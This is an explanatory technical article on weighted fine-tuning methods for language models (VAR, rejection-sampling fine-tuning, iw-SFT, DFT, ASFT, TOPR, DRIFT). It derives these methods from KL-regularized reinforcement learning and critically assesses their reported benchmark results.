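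Tang and Munos found that the choice matters little while the policy stays near the reference model. On the same kind of mathematics problems, with β = 0.001, using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient gave similar rewards at each distance from the reference. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing only the KL divergence, which started out large. With k3 in the loss, the divergence fell little. The correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and gradients that included each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster still.

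When GRPO makes several updates on one batch, its penalty has a further error, because it treats tokens sampled from the older policy, p_old, as samples from the current one. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by multiplying each token's k3 by p_θ/p_old. The correction matters even for the first update, when all these ratios equal one, because the ratio still has a gradient, which supplies the part of the penalty's gradient that k3 in the loss otherwise lacks.

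Zhang and colleagues tested their methods with Qwen3-4B on problems from AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition. After 400 training steps, a version with the corrected KL(p_θ‖p_old) penalty solved 50.7%, compared with 44.7% for DAPO and 33.5% for GRPO. A version that penalized KL(p_old‖p_θ) instead scored lower on AIME 2025 but higher on AIME 2024. In Zhang and colleagues' methods, the penalty pulls towards a regularly updated copy of the policy. The methods compared also differ in how they clip large ratios and select prompts, so the six-point lead over DAPO does not isolate the effect of the corrected penalty.

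### Deriving the weighted loss

The reverse KL averages over p_θ, so the online gradient does too. The forward KL, KL(p*‖p_θ), averages over p*, which doesn't change during training. Mu and colleagues use the forward KL to derive a supervised loss for multi-turn trajectories, and *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does the same for single responses. The derivation has three steps.

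Minimizing the forward KL means minimizing the cross-entropy −E_{p*}[ log p_θ(τ|x) ], where τ is drawn from the target p*. This is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss with p* in place of the data distribution. Training on samples from p* would therefore be enough, but p* is a formula, and we have no model that generates from it directly.

Importance sampling moves the average to a distribution that does have a generator. Multiplying and dividing by p_ref gives

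−E_{p*}[ log p_θ(τ|x) ] = −E_{p_ref}[ ( p*(τ|x)/p_ref(τ|x) ) · log p_θ(τ|x) ]

This is valid because p* gives probability only to trajectories that the reference model can produce.

Substituting the formula for p* then cancels p_ref from the ratio and leaves

L(θ) = −E[ w(τ) · log p_θ(τ|x) ], with w(τ) = exp(R(τ)/β)/Z(x) and τ drawn from p_ref(·|x)

This is weighted fine-tuning. Neither the weight nor the distribution of the samples depends on θ, so one set of trajectories can be used throughout training. In code, the only change from supervised fine-tuning is that the loss of every token the policy generated is multiplied by the weight.

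At the start of training, when the policy is still the reference model, the online and weighted gradients differ only in the factor that multiplies ∇log p_θ. Up to an overall scale, this factor is R/β for the online gradient and exp(R/β)/Z for the weighted one. If the returns differ by much less than β, the two factors differ only by a constant, which averages out, so the two methods take nearly the same first step. At small β, the exponential concentrates the update on the best trajectories. The weight is always positive, while the online factor can be negative, so the weighted loss never directly lowers the probability of a bad trajectory. That probability falls only because better trajectories become more likely and the probabilities must sum to one.

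Z(x) is unknown, but the samples themselves provide an estimate. With K trajectories τ₁ … τ_K for a prompt, Mu and colleagues use

Ẑ(x) = (1/K) · Σ_j exp(R(τ_j)/β)

w_k = exp(R(τ_k)/β)/Ẑ(x)

For example, four trajectories with returns of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 get weights of 2.44, 0.90, 0.33 and 0.33 at β = 0.5. The weights for each prompt sum to K, so every prompt has the same total weight.

Leaving out Z(x) would change how much each prompt counts in the loss, though not the target for any one prompt. With pass/fail returns and β = 0.1, a prompt that the reference model passes half the time would count about 50 times as much as one it passes 1% of the time. Because a real model shares its parameters among prompts, it would fit the easy prompts at the expense of the hard ones. A model that could match each prompt's target separately would not be affected.

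No estimated weight can exceed K. On the 1% prompt, a passing trajectory should have a weight of about 100, but with eight samples it gets at most 8. If all eight fail, which happens 92% of the time, each gets a weight of 1, and the model is trained to imitate the failures. The estimated weights approach the true ones as K grows, but the number of samples needed depends on how unequal the true weights are.

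### What "equivalent" means

Mu and colleagues describe weighted fine-tuning as equivalent to the KL-regularized objective. They prove two things. If some θ makes the policy equal to p*, both divergences are zero there, so they have the same global optimum. If no θ does, the two divergences still nearly agree for policies close to p*. They differ by at most a constant times the cube of the total variation distance between the policy and p*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The divergences themselves shrink only with the square of that distance.

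Suppose the target gives two answers a probability of one half each. A policy with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 has a reverse KL of 0.00501 nats and a forward KL of 0.00503. With probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, the reverse KL is 0.49 and the forward KL is 0.83. (Schulman's estimators rely on the same fact, since k2 has little bias when the distributions are close because its average agrees with the KL divergence to second order.)

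When a policy can't match the target exactly, minimizing the forward KL and minimizing the reverse KL can lead to different policies. Suppose a program must name a variable on one line and use it on the next. Under the target, the name is i half the time and n half the time, and it is always the same on both lines. Now consider a policy that can only pick the two names independently. It minimizes the forward KL by picking each name half the time on both lines, so half of its programs fail. It minimizes the reverse KL by always picking i or always picking n, so every program works but the policy never uses the other name. A language model can easily remember a variable name, but its limits may force similar compromises on harder patterns.

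The two divergences differ because they average over different distributions. The forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it penalizes omissions severely and extra outputs mildly. If a policy samples from the target 90% of the time and otherwise writes nonsense that the target never would, its forward KL is only −log 0.9, or 0.11 nats, while its reverse KL is infinite. The reverse KL averages over the policy's outputs, so it penalizes omissions only mildly. A policy that drops half of the target's probability and keeps the rest in proportion has a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and an infinite forward KL.

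Only the reverse KL corresponds to the penalized score. In the four-trajectory example at β = 0.1, a policy that produces only the two trajectories with a return of 1, in the ratio nine to one, scores 0.770, just below the maximum of 0.772. Its forward KL is infinite because the target still produces τ₂ 2% of the time. The reference model scores only 0.25, but its forward KL is finite, at 2.18 nats. The weighted loss is therefore lower for the reference model than for a policy that is almost optimal for J_β. Unless the policy is already near the target, a falling weighted loss does not guarantee that the penalized score is rising.

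A finite data set further weakens the equivalence. Online training computes the penalty from p_ref on the policy's current samples, whereas weighted fine-tuning uses the reference model only through the stored trajectories it generated. A flexible enough model, trained for long enough, will give all its probability to those trajectories in proportion to their weights, and no term in the loss keeps it close to p_ref. Stopping early or adding an explicit penalty can limit this, but neither is part of the derivation.

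### Data from another distribution

The weight exp(R/β)/Z is correct only if the reference model generated the data. If the trajectories came from another distribution μ, such as a stronger model or human writers, the importance weight is p*/μ, which gives

w(τ) = ( exp(R(τ)/β)/Z(x) ) · ( p_ref(τ|x)/μ(τ|x) )

The extra factor reduces the weight of trajectories that μ produces more often than the reference model would. If the data contain the example's four trajectories in equal numbers and β = 0.5, the correct weight is 1.11 for τ₁, which has a return of zero, and 0.14 for τ₄, which has a perfect return. The reference model produces τ₁ 60% of the time and τ₄ only 1% of the time. The target distribution favors τ₄ more than the reference model does because of its higher return, but not enough to offset that difference.

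If the extra factor is missing, the loss still has a well-defined optimum, but a different one:

p(τ|x) ∝ μ(τ|x) · exp(R(τ)/β)

This is the solution of the penalized problem with μ as the reference. In the example, it gives τ₄ a probability of 40%, compared with 3% under the intended target. The change is not visible in the code, because the loss looks the same and training still starts from p_ref.

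For example, Du and colleagues assume in their derivation that responses are sampled from the reference model, but for their main experiment they trained on OffsetBias, an existing set of preferred and rejected responses. The exponentiated rewards then reweight the distribution of that data set instead of the reference model's. A developer may want this if the data are better than anything the reference model writes. But β no longer controls the distance from the starting model, so results obtained this way provide little evidence about how well weighted fine-tuning approximates the original objective.

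Including the factor is often impractical. Nobody can compute μ(τ|x) for text by unknown authors. When μ is a known model, the ratio can be computed, but it is a product over all tokens, so small differences compound. A 1% difference per token, always in the same direction, becomes a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Reweighting also cannot make up for trajectories that μ never produces.

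The reference also changes if training proceeds in rounds, with each newly trained model generating the data for the next. Without the factor p_ref/μ, where μ is the model that generated the round's data, every round multiplies the previous distribution by exp(R/β) again. If each round reaches its exact optimum, k rounds at temperature β end at the target for temperature β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this result for online training that resets its reference model to the current policy. For example, five rounds at β = 0.5 end at the target for β = 0.1, and more rounds approach the collapsed optimum of pure reward maximization. To keep the original target, each round's weights must include p_ref/μ.

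### Earlier methods

Weighted fine-tuning is older than its use on language models. Reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007 for control problems, repeatedly fits a new policy to the current policy's actions, weighting each action by its exponentiated return. Each round uses data from the current policy, so the reference moves as described above. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as based on expectation–maximization, a general method for fitting models with unobserved variables. Relative entropy policy search, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2010, derives a similar update from a hard limit on the KL divergence, and the temperature is the Lagrange multiplier of that limit.

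*Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) applied the idea to models that generate sequences. Its reward measures how close an output is to a known correct one, for instance by the number of edits between them. Its target is proportional to the exponentiated reward, with no reference model, and is simple enough to sample from directly, so the method needs no importance weights. To draw a sample, it counts the sentences at each edit distance (estimating the count for larger distances), picks a distance with probability proportional to that count times the exponentiated reward, and then picks a sentence at that distance. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) credits this work with showing that its loss and reinforcement learning minimize the same KL divergence in opposite directions. It also criticizes the target as a heuristic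 whose optimum may not give the best decisions even with unlimited data, and proposes a different one.

Peng and colleagues returned to control problems and made the use of old data explicit by storing trajectories from many past policies and treating the mixture as μ. They penalize divergence from μ itself because importance weights that correct for the age of the data would add variance. Their method also subtracts a baseline V(s), the average return from the current state s, so an action's weight is exp((R − V(s))/β). In the exact target, V(s) would cancel against the partition function. Their loss omits the partition function, and the baseline partly takes its place by keeping states with high returns from dominating the fit. They report that the baseline substantially improved results over reward-weighted regression. The method was competitive with established algorithms on standard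 simulated control tasks, and with fixed data sets it learned better policies than most methods designed to reuse old data.

Advantage-weighted regression also differs from weighted fine-tuning in that its derivation weights each action by the average return that follows under μ, whereas p* requires the soft value. The two can diverge over several steps. In the example of tokens A and B above, weighting by average return nearly eliminated a trajectory with a perfect return.

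In 2021, Khalifa and colleagues introduced generative distributional control, which brought the forward KL to pretrained language models. Korbak concludes that such distribution matching is "strictly more general" than RLHF and includes it as a special case. That phrase overstates the difference, because for any target p that gives probability only to text the reference model can produce, the reward β · log(p/p_ref) makes p the optimum of the KL-regularized objective. The main differences are that distribution matching doesn't require the designer to express the target as a reward and leaves open which divergence to minimize.

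## Weighted fine-tuning on single responses

When each trajectory is a single response to a prompt, weighted fine-tuning needs only prompts, responses and scores. Several methods train this way with different weights. Changing the weight usually changes the target, so some of these methods do not train the model toward p*.

### Exponential weights: VAR

Du and colleagues call their method Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR). Its weight is the one derived above, exp(R/β)/Z(x), with R from a reward model, so its target is p* if the reference model generated the responses. The difficulty is Z(x), because estimating it properly takes several responses to the same prompt. VAR instead borrows the responses to the other prompts in the same small batch. For a batch of B pairs (x_i, y_i), it computes

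Ẑ(x_i) = (1/B) · Σ_j exp(R(x_i, y_j)/β) · p_ref(y_j|x_i)

where R(x_i, y_j) is the score of y_j as an answer to prompt x_i.

This formula does not match the definition of Z(x), which is the average of exp(R/β) over samples from the reference model. Du and colleagues describe the responses as such samples. If so, probable responses already appear more often, and multiplying by p_ref counts their probability twice. The p_ref factor would be correct, up to a constant, if the responses were drawn uniformly from all possible texts. Du and colleagues also assume uniform sampling, but answers to a few other questions are far from a uniform sample.

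The error has a large effect on the weights. Suppose y_i has 50 tokens, each with a probability of one half, and y_j is an equally long answer to a different question, whose tokens are on average a fifth as probable after x_i. Then p_ref(y_j|x_i) is smaller than p_ref(y_i|x_i) by a factor of about 10³⁵, and the reward of y_j would have to be about 80β higher to make up the difference. The response's own term therefore dominates the sum, and

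exp(R(x_i, y_i)/β)/Ẑ(x_i) ≈ B/p_ref(y_i|x_i)

The reward cancels out. The remaining weight is larger for less probable responses, and on samples from the reference model it would make every response equally probable under the target, regardless of quality. The weights would also be enormous, about 10¹⁶ in this example with B = 8. The experiments may therefore have used a somewhat different calculation, such as one based on average probabilities per token.

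Du and colleagues compared ways of estimating Z on Qwen2.5-7B. With batches of 2, 4 and 8, the average score on four benchmarks was 67.5, 68.3 and 68.4, and estimating Z from fresh reference-model samples for each prompt gave 68.3. But the training set held only the best-rated response to each prompt, so a weight could change how much a prompt counted but could not favor one response over another. The test is therefore weak evidence about how best to estimate Z.

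The main experiments trained models on 8,500 examples from OffsetBias and tested them on conversations that call for helpful or harmless answers. They compared VAR chiefly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The experiments used ten Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, starting from both the pretrained and the supervised fine-tuned version of each. VAR got a higher average reward than DPO in 19 of the 20 cases. Starting from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 37.7, VAR reached 62.1 and DPO reached 59.5. Starting from the fine-tuned version, VAR's lead was only 0.3 points (68.3 against 68.0).

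The reward model that supplied the training weights also gave these scores, so a separate judge is a useful check. With the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o rated VAR's answers above the data set's own preferred answers 71% of the time, compared with 49% for DPO. The reward model gives long answers higher scores (60.8 for a rambling DPO answer about the size of a car's gas tank and 31.7 for a short, accurate VAR answer), but DPO produced the longer answers, so length does not explain VAR's lead. A more serious gap is that the tables of rewards and benchmark scores include no model trained on the same responses with equal weights, so they show that the whole method works but not how much the weights contribute.

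VAR also scored close to GRPO with less training time. On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO scored 68.2 and VAR 67.3, and one pass through the data took 2 hours 54 minutes for GRPO and 42 minutes for VAR. On Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO scored 60.3 in 3 hours 8 minutes and VAR 61.5 in 37 minutes. VAR was four to five times as fast per pass, although it computes its rewards before training starts. The Llama comparison may also favor VAR, because the GRPO run was probably not well tuned. DPO reached 69.0 on the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and the GRPO run also started from a supervised model.

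### Training only on successes

A common method, often called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, samples several responses per prompt and trains only on the correct ones. This is weighted fine-tuning with a pass/fail return and a very small β. As β approaches zero, the weight of a pass approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the reference model's pass rate, and the weight of a failure approaches zero, so the target becomes the filtered model described earlier. The weights are already close to these limits at ordinary values of β. With β = 0.1 and a pass rate of one half, a pass has a weight of 2.00 and a failure has a weight of 0.00009.

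People often give every correct response the same weight and leave out the factor 1/ρ, so easy prompts count for more, as they do whenever Z(x) is left out. Dividing each response's weight by the number of correct responses to its prompt gives the same total weight to every prompt with at least one correct response.

### A moving weight: iw-SFT

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the expected return without a KL penalty. Importance sampling writes it as an average over the reference model's samples:

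J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · p_θ(τ|x)/p_ref(τ|x) ], with τ drawn from p_ref(·|x)

Any positive number z is at least 1 + log z. Applying this to the ratio gives a lower bound for returns that are never negative:

J(θ) ≥ E[ R(τ) · (1 + log( p_θ(τ|x)/p_ref(τ|x) )) ]

With pass/fail returns, the bound depends on θ only through the average log-probability of the successful samples. Supervised training on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on expected return. The bound is exact when the policy equals the reference model and becomes looser as the policy moves away from it.

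Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, the right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the reference policy pulls each equally often. One third of the successful pulls are on the left lever, so a policy trained to imitate them gets an average reward of 5/6. Always pulling the right lever would get a reward of 1, but the lower bound for that policy is minus infinity because it assigns zero probability to the successful left pulls in the data.

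The example depends on the reward for a given response being random. If every response either always passes or always fails, the filtered model always passes, so it has the highest possible expected return no matter how loose the bound is. For mathematics problems with a fixed answer checker, a loose bound matters only to the extent that the model cannot fit the filtered data exactly.

To tighten the bound, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT) gives each successful trajectory the weight q(τ)/p_ref(τ), where q is a recent copy of the policy. The bound gets tighter as q approaches the current policy. In the lever example, each time the policy finishes fitting the weighted data and q is updated, the odds of pulling the right lever double, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and so on.

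iw-SFT has no fixed target. Without a cap on the weights, it moves toward maximizing expected return, which makes the policy collapse. Qin and Springenberg acknowledge that their policy collapses onto one lever. The weights can also grow very large because they are products over many tokens, so the method clips and smooths them. Clipping constrains the policy somewhat but does not restore p* as the target.

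For their main language experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces written by another model. That model's probabilities were not available, so they used the starting model's probabilities in the denominator of the ratio instead. The ratio then measures how far training has moved the policy, and does not correct for the traces having come from a different model.

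The resulting model solved 66.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same traces. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point lead amounts to three problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 64.1% against 60.6%, and on MATH-500 the two models were nearly equal. Qin and Springenberg report results for the first AIME 2025 exam on the model's download page. There, iw-SFT scored 53.3%, one problem fewer than the ordinary model's 60.0%.

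In a simulated kitchen where a robot arm handles objects, ordinary fine-tuning scored 45.6. Using quality scores to sample better demonstrations more often raised this to 58.2, and adding the moving weight raised it to 61.8. Most of the gain came from the quality scores, and the 3.6-point gain from the moving weight was smaller than the variation between training runs.

### Weighting tokens by their probability: DFT

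*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) proposes dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which needs neither a reward nor a reference model. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Because ∇log p = ∇p/p, the ordinary loss makes its largest updates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Multiplying by p cancels the division, so DFT in effect maximizes the token's probability instead of its log-probability.

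Wu and colleagues present DFT as a correction to an implicit reward in supervised training. Supervised training can be written as a policy gradient over the model's own samples, where the demonstrated response gets a reward of 1/p_θ(y|x) and every other response gets zero. The demonstrated response's reward is very large when its probability under the model is low, and DFT replaces that reward with 1.

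The change also alters the target. Suppose the data continue a text with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. The ordinary loss is lowest when the model matches those probabilities. DFT instead maximizes 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of A, and this is highest when p is 1. DFT's optimum is thus the most common continuation in the data, whereas the optimum of weighted fine-tuning is a reweighted distribution. In practice, the starting model also matters, because a token with a probability of 0.001 gets a thousandth of its usual gradient. The model therefore learns little from tokens it gives low probability.

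DFT worked well on mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.6% with DFT. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 21.3%, 23.6% and 37.2%, and for Llama-3.1-8B they were 1.0%, 6.3% and 11.0%. DFT beat iw-SFT on every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where iw-SFT scored 39.6%. The derivation suggests weighting by the probability of the whole response, but this had almost no effect because those probabilities are so small.

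Another experiment applied DFT to filtered samples. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generated four responses to each of 100,000 questions, and about 140,000 of the responses were correct. Training on the correct responses with equal weights gave an average accuracy of 24.0%, and DFT gave 35.4%. DPO reached 23.2%, PPO 28.7% and GRPO 32.0%. Since equal weighting and DFT used the same data, the 11-point difference is good evidence that the token weights matter.

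DFT does poorly when the model has to learn something new. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, the model's accuracy was 31.2% before training, 36.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 30.1% after DFT. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces outputs to which the model already gives high probability.

Tests by other groups gave mixed results. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 73.9 to 47.3 with DFT and to 43.9 with iw-SFT. In all three comparisons in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which cover tasks outside the training domain, DFT preserved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, better than ordinary fine-tuning did, but scored lower on GPQA. *PriFT* (2026) reports that models trained with DFT start out stronger than ordinary fine-tuned ones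 but gain less from later reinforcement learning, especially when a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. This is expected of a loss whose optimum keeps only the most common continuation.

### Adding a KL penalty back: ASFT

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trace DFT's failures to a feedback loop. Responses that are already probable get larger weights, which makes them more probable still, and the policy drifts away from the starting model while learning from less and less of the data. Their method, ASFT, adds a penalty to the DFT loss:

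L_ASFT(θ) = L_DFT(θ) + λ · E[ KL( p_base(·|s) ‖ p_θ(·|s) ) ]

Here, s is a position in the training text, p_base is the starting model and λ is 0.05. The optimum is not p*, because the divergence is in the opposite direction to the one in J_β and reward enters the loss only through the choice of demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues tried both directions on medical questions and found that the one used here worked better.

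The table gives the average scores on three medical, four coding and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Medicine (Llama-2-7B, 10,000 examples) | Code (Llama-2-7B, 10,000 examples) | Mathematics (Qwen2.5-7B, 100,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 20.3 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 26.4 | 19.2 |
| iw-SFT | 33.0 | 25.7 | – |
| DFT | 29.2 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 27.0 | 30.5 |

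DFT made the model worse at medicine and slightly worse at code, and adding the penalty reversed both losses. (In a second table by Zhu and colleagues, DFT's medical score is even lower, at 26.0.) The penalty is not enough by itself, since adding it to ordinary fine-tuning lowered the medical score to 31.0 and left mathematics unchanged. ASFT also does not always lead. With 30,000 mathematics examples, it scored 27.2 and DFT scored 27.7.

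On the medical benchmarks, ASFT nearly matched the 42.3 scored by DAPO, an online method derived from GRPO. Training took 0.65 hours for ASFT and 21.6 for DAPO. DAPO scored 44.1 when it started from the ASFT model and 40.2 when it started from an ordinary fine-tuned model. The main drawback of ASFT is that it keeps the starting model in memory, which raises memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A version that trains only a small set of added parameters used 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5.

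### Learning from failures

None of the methods so far gives failed responses a negative weight, and Du and colleagues defend this choice. The loss on a response is −log p_θ(y|x), which cannot fall below zero, so a positive multiple of it cannot either. With a weight of −1, the loss becomes log p_θ(y|x), which has no lower limit. Training can keep reducing it by making a single stored failure ever less probable, which also damages other outputs because they depend on the same parameters.

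Online training with negative rewards mostly avoids this problem, because a response that becomes improbable also stops being sampled. In a fixed data set, the response remains, and training keeps lowering its probability.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, argue that discarding failures is costly too. On hard problems most samples fail, so most of the computation spent generating them goes to waste, and training on successes alone keeps the policy closer to the distribution that produced the data. Their method, TOPR, uses both kinds of sample but reduces the weight of a failure as the policy unlearns it. If μ is the distribution that generated the data and the rewards are 1 and −1, the weights on ∇log p_θ(τ|x) are

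success: 1

failure: −min( p_θ(τ|x)/μ(τ|x), 1 )

Successful responses get the ordinary supervised update. A failed response that is now a hundredth as probable as when it was sampled gets a hundredth of its original weight, so the update against it shrinks as it becomes less probable. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this weighting keeps the objective bounded, and that any fixed minimum weight on failures would make it unbounded again.

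If a policy could represent any distribution, TOPR and filtered fine-tuning would have the same optimum on prompts with at least one success. That optimum puts no probability on failures and keeps the successes in the same proportions as in the data. Negative weights therefore mainly affect how well a real model approaches the optimum from limited data. They also provide the only training signal on prompts where every sample failed.

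Le Roux and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They generated 16 solutions to each training problem and made one pass over them without a KL penalty. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, gave failures a fixed negative weight. The model improved at first, then collapsed until most of its outputs contained no readable answer. PPO made little progress because its clipping soon switched off most updates. DPO did better, and TOPR reached the highest accuracy. Training on only the successes was stable but clearly worse than TOPR, which left fewer problems with few or no correct solutions. On the harder MATH problems, TOPR nearly doubled the original model's accuracy.

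Accuracy depended heavily on how the weight was split between successes and failures. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards changes this split. If a data set has equal numbers of each, a baseline of 0.6 turns rewards of 1 and −1 into 0.4 and −1.6, so successes carry 20% of the total weight. In online training a baseline affects only the noise in the gradient, but here it changes what the model learns. Accuracy was highest when successes carried 10–20% of the weight, whether they made up 10% or 50% of the data, and it fell markedly when they carried more than 50%.

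Reducing the weight of failures mainly makes training more robust. Standard importance sampling, which weights both successes and failures by the full ratio p_θ/μ, performed as well as TOPR under the default settings. When 60% of the data were failures and the limit on gradient size was much looser, TOPR improved on the original model, while standard importance sampling made it worse. By the end of training, 31% of solutions from the model trained with standard importance sampling were unusable, compared with 12% for the original model.

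Le Roux and colleagues also ran TOPR in rounds, with each new model generating the next data set. For each problem they drew 64 solutions, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen failures. The model reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% when they chose samples at random. This selection helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were still scarce and discarding any of them hurt training.

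## Weighted fine-tuning on multi-turn trajectories

Weighted fine-tuning still gives a multi-turn trajectory a single weight, which applies to every token the policy generated. The probability of the feedback between turns doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient.

### Why stored dialogues are attractive

Online training has to generate complete dialogues at every update. The model can't write the turns of one dialogue in parallel, because each response depends on the feedback on the previous one. A run of 200 updates, each using 128 dialogues of up to five responses, needs as many as 128,000 responses, and no batch can start until the previous update has finished.

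With a fixed reference model, a developer can generate all the dialogues in parallel before training starts. The return and β affect only the weights, so the developer can also try another β or reward on the same dialogues.

This works only if the reference model already produces good dialogues sometimes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares an agent trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning with its base model. The base model assigned the trained agent's single-turn responses a mean negative log-probability of 12.2, compared with 10.25 for its own responses. That gap makes a response about seven times less probable, which is a small difference for one turn. If the gap recurred over ten turns, the whole dialogue would be about 300 million times less probable. A set of stored dialogues may therefore include most of the single moves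 a good agent needs, but few long dialogues made up entirely of such moves.

### How DRIFT works

Mu and colleagues designed DRIFT for problems that a model may attempt several times. A program checks each answer. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a fixed message, "Incorrect. Please think again.", and tries again. The dialogue ends at the first correct answer or after five attempts.

The reference model generates 16 trajectories for each prompt, and each trajectory gets the return

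R(τ) = c · γ^(L−1) − λ · (1 − E/L)

Here c is 1 if the last answer is correct and 0 otherwise, L is the number of attempts used, and E is the number of distinct responses among them. With γ = 0.9, solving the problem on the second attempt gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. With λ = 0.5, giving the same wrong answer five times incurs a penalty of 0.4.

The weights are exp(R(τ)/β)/Ẑ(x), as before, with β = 0.1. Suppose a prompt had only four trajectories. One succeeds on the first attempt, one succeeds on the second, one succeeds on the third after repeating a wrong answer, and one fails with five different answers. Their returns are 1, 0.9, 0.64 and 0, and their weights are 2.87, 1.05, 0.08 and 0.0001. The failure has almost no influence, and the first-attempt success counts nearly three times as much as the second-attempt success.

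Training then runs for 200 updates on batches of 128 examples. Each example is the last response in a trajectory, with the whole preceding dialogue as context.

### What DRIFT achieved

Mu and colleagues trained on competition mathematics and tested on six benchmarks, three in mathematics and three in general knowledge and science. A question counts as solved if the model answers it correctly within five attempts, with the same feedback as in training. The table gives the average over the six benchmarks. UFO and SCoRe are online reinforcement learning methods for the same kind of task.

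| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 48.1 | 64.8 |
| Same trajectories, equal weights | 54.9 | 50.0 | 65.6 |
| SCoRe (two attempts) | 57.4 | 52.9 | – |
| UFO (five attempts) | 60.2 | 56.1 | 67.9 |
| DRIFT | 60.5 | 55.6 | 68.3 |

DRIFT and UFO are effectively tied, with gaps of at most half a point. Mu and colleagues report one figure per method, with no repeated runs or error bars. The limited number of test questions alone gives each average for the 3-billion-parameter model a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. Most of that error comes from GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions. The lead over equal weights is much larger: 5.6 points on both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.7 on Qwen2.5-7B.

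The exponential weighting accounts for only part of that lead. About 26% of the stored trajectories end in a wrong answer, and the equal-weight baseline trains on those answers along with the correct ones, so DRIFT would gain something just by leaving them out. A baseline trained on every correct final response with equal weights would have been a sharper comparison. The nearest baseline, a version of the STaR method, trained only on second attempts that corrected a wrong first one, and it averaged 55.1 on Qwen2.5-3B.

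The repetition penalty also contributes. Without it, DRIFT's average on the same model fell from 60.5 to 58.0, and its GPQA score fell from 72.7 to 67.5. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeats an answer is certain to find the right one within five attempts. The untrained model scored 47.9, and training on mathematics problems is unlikely to have taught it much chemistry or biology, so much of the gain probably comes from varying its guesses. Mu and colleagues show a chemistry question on which the UFO-trained model repeated the same reasoning and changed only the option it chose until it was correct. On the mathematics benchmarks, where elimination helps less, DRIFT led UFO by 1.0 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 1.3 on Llama.

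DRIFT's clearest advantage is speed. Mu and colleagues measured GPU time on two kinds of hardware, counting both trajectory generation and model updates. As they allowed more attempts per problem, UFO's time rose steeply, while DRIFT's stayed close to that of ordinary supervised training.

A β of 0.1 worked best among the values tested. Larger values made the weights more equal and reduced the gains from later attempts. Smaller values concentrated the weight on a few trajectories and made training less stable, though no run collapsed. Lowering γ led the model to solve more of its problems on early attempts. The wording of the feedback made little difference, and the single word "Incorrect" worked slightly better than the message used in training.

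DRIFT also worked as a first stage for online training. On Qwen2.5-3B, 100 updates of DRIFT followed by 100 of UFO averaged 2.3 points more than 200 updates of UFO. Starting with equal-weight training instead gave no gain over UFO alone, so the weights seem to matter here and not just the supervised warm-up. (Regenerating the trajectories halfway through a DRIFT run helped too, but less.)

### Training only on the last response

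The derivation of the weighted loss applies a trajectory's weight to all of its responses, but DRIFT trains only on the last one. Every earlier response was wrong, because a correct one would have ended the dialogue. If a trajectory succeeds on the third attempt, training on all three responses teaches the model to write two wrong answers first. When Mu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on all responses, its accuracy on MATH500 was lower and its learning curve less smooth than when they trained it only on the last.

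They call their choice an approximation and bound the resulting change in the average gradient. The bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, which is 16 here, and to the average number of omitted responses, so the bound doesn't show that the change is small.

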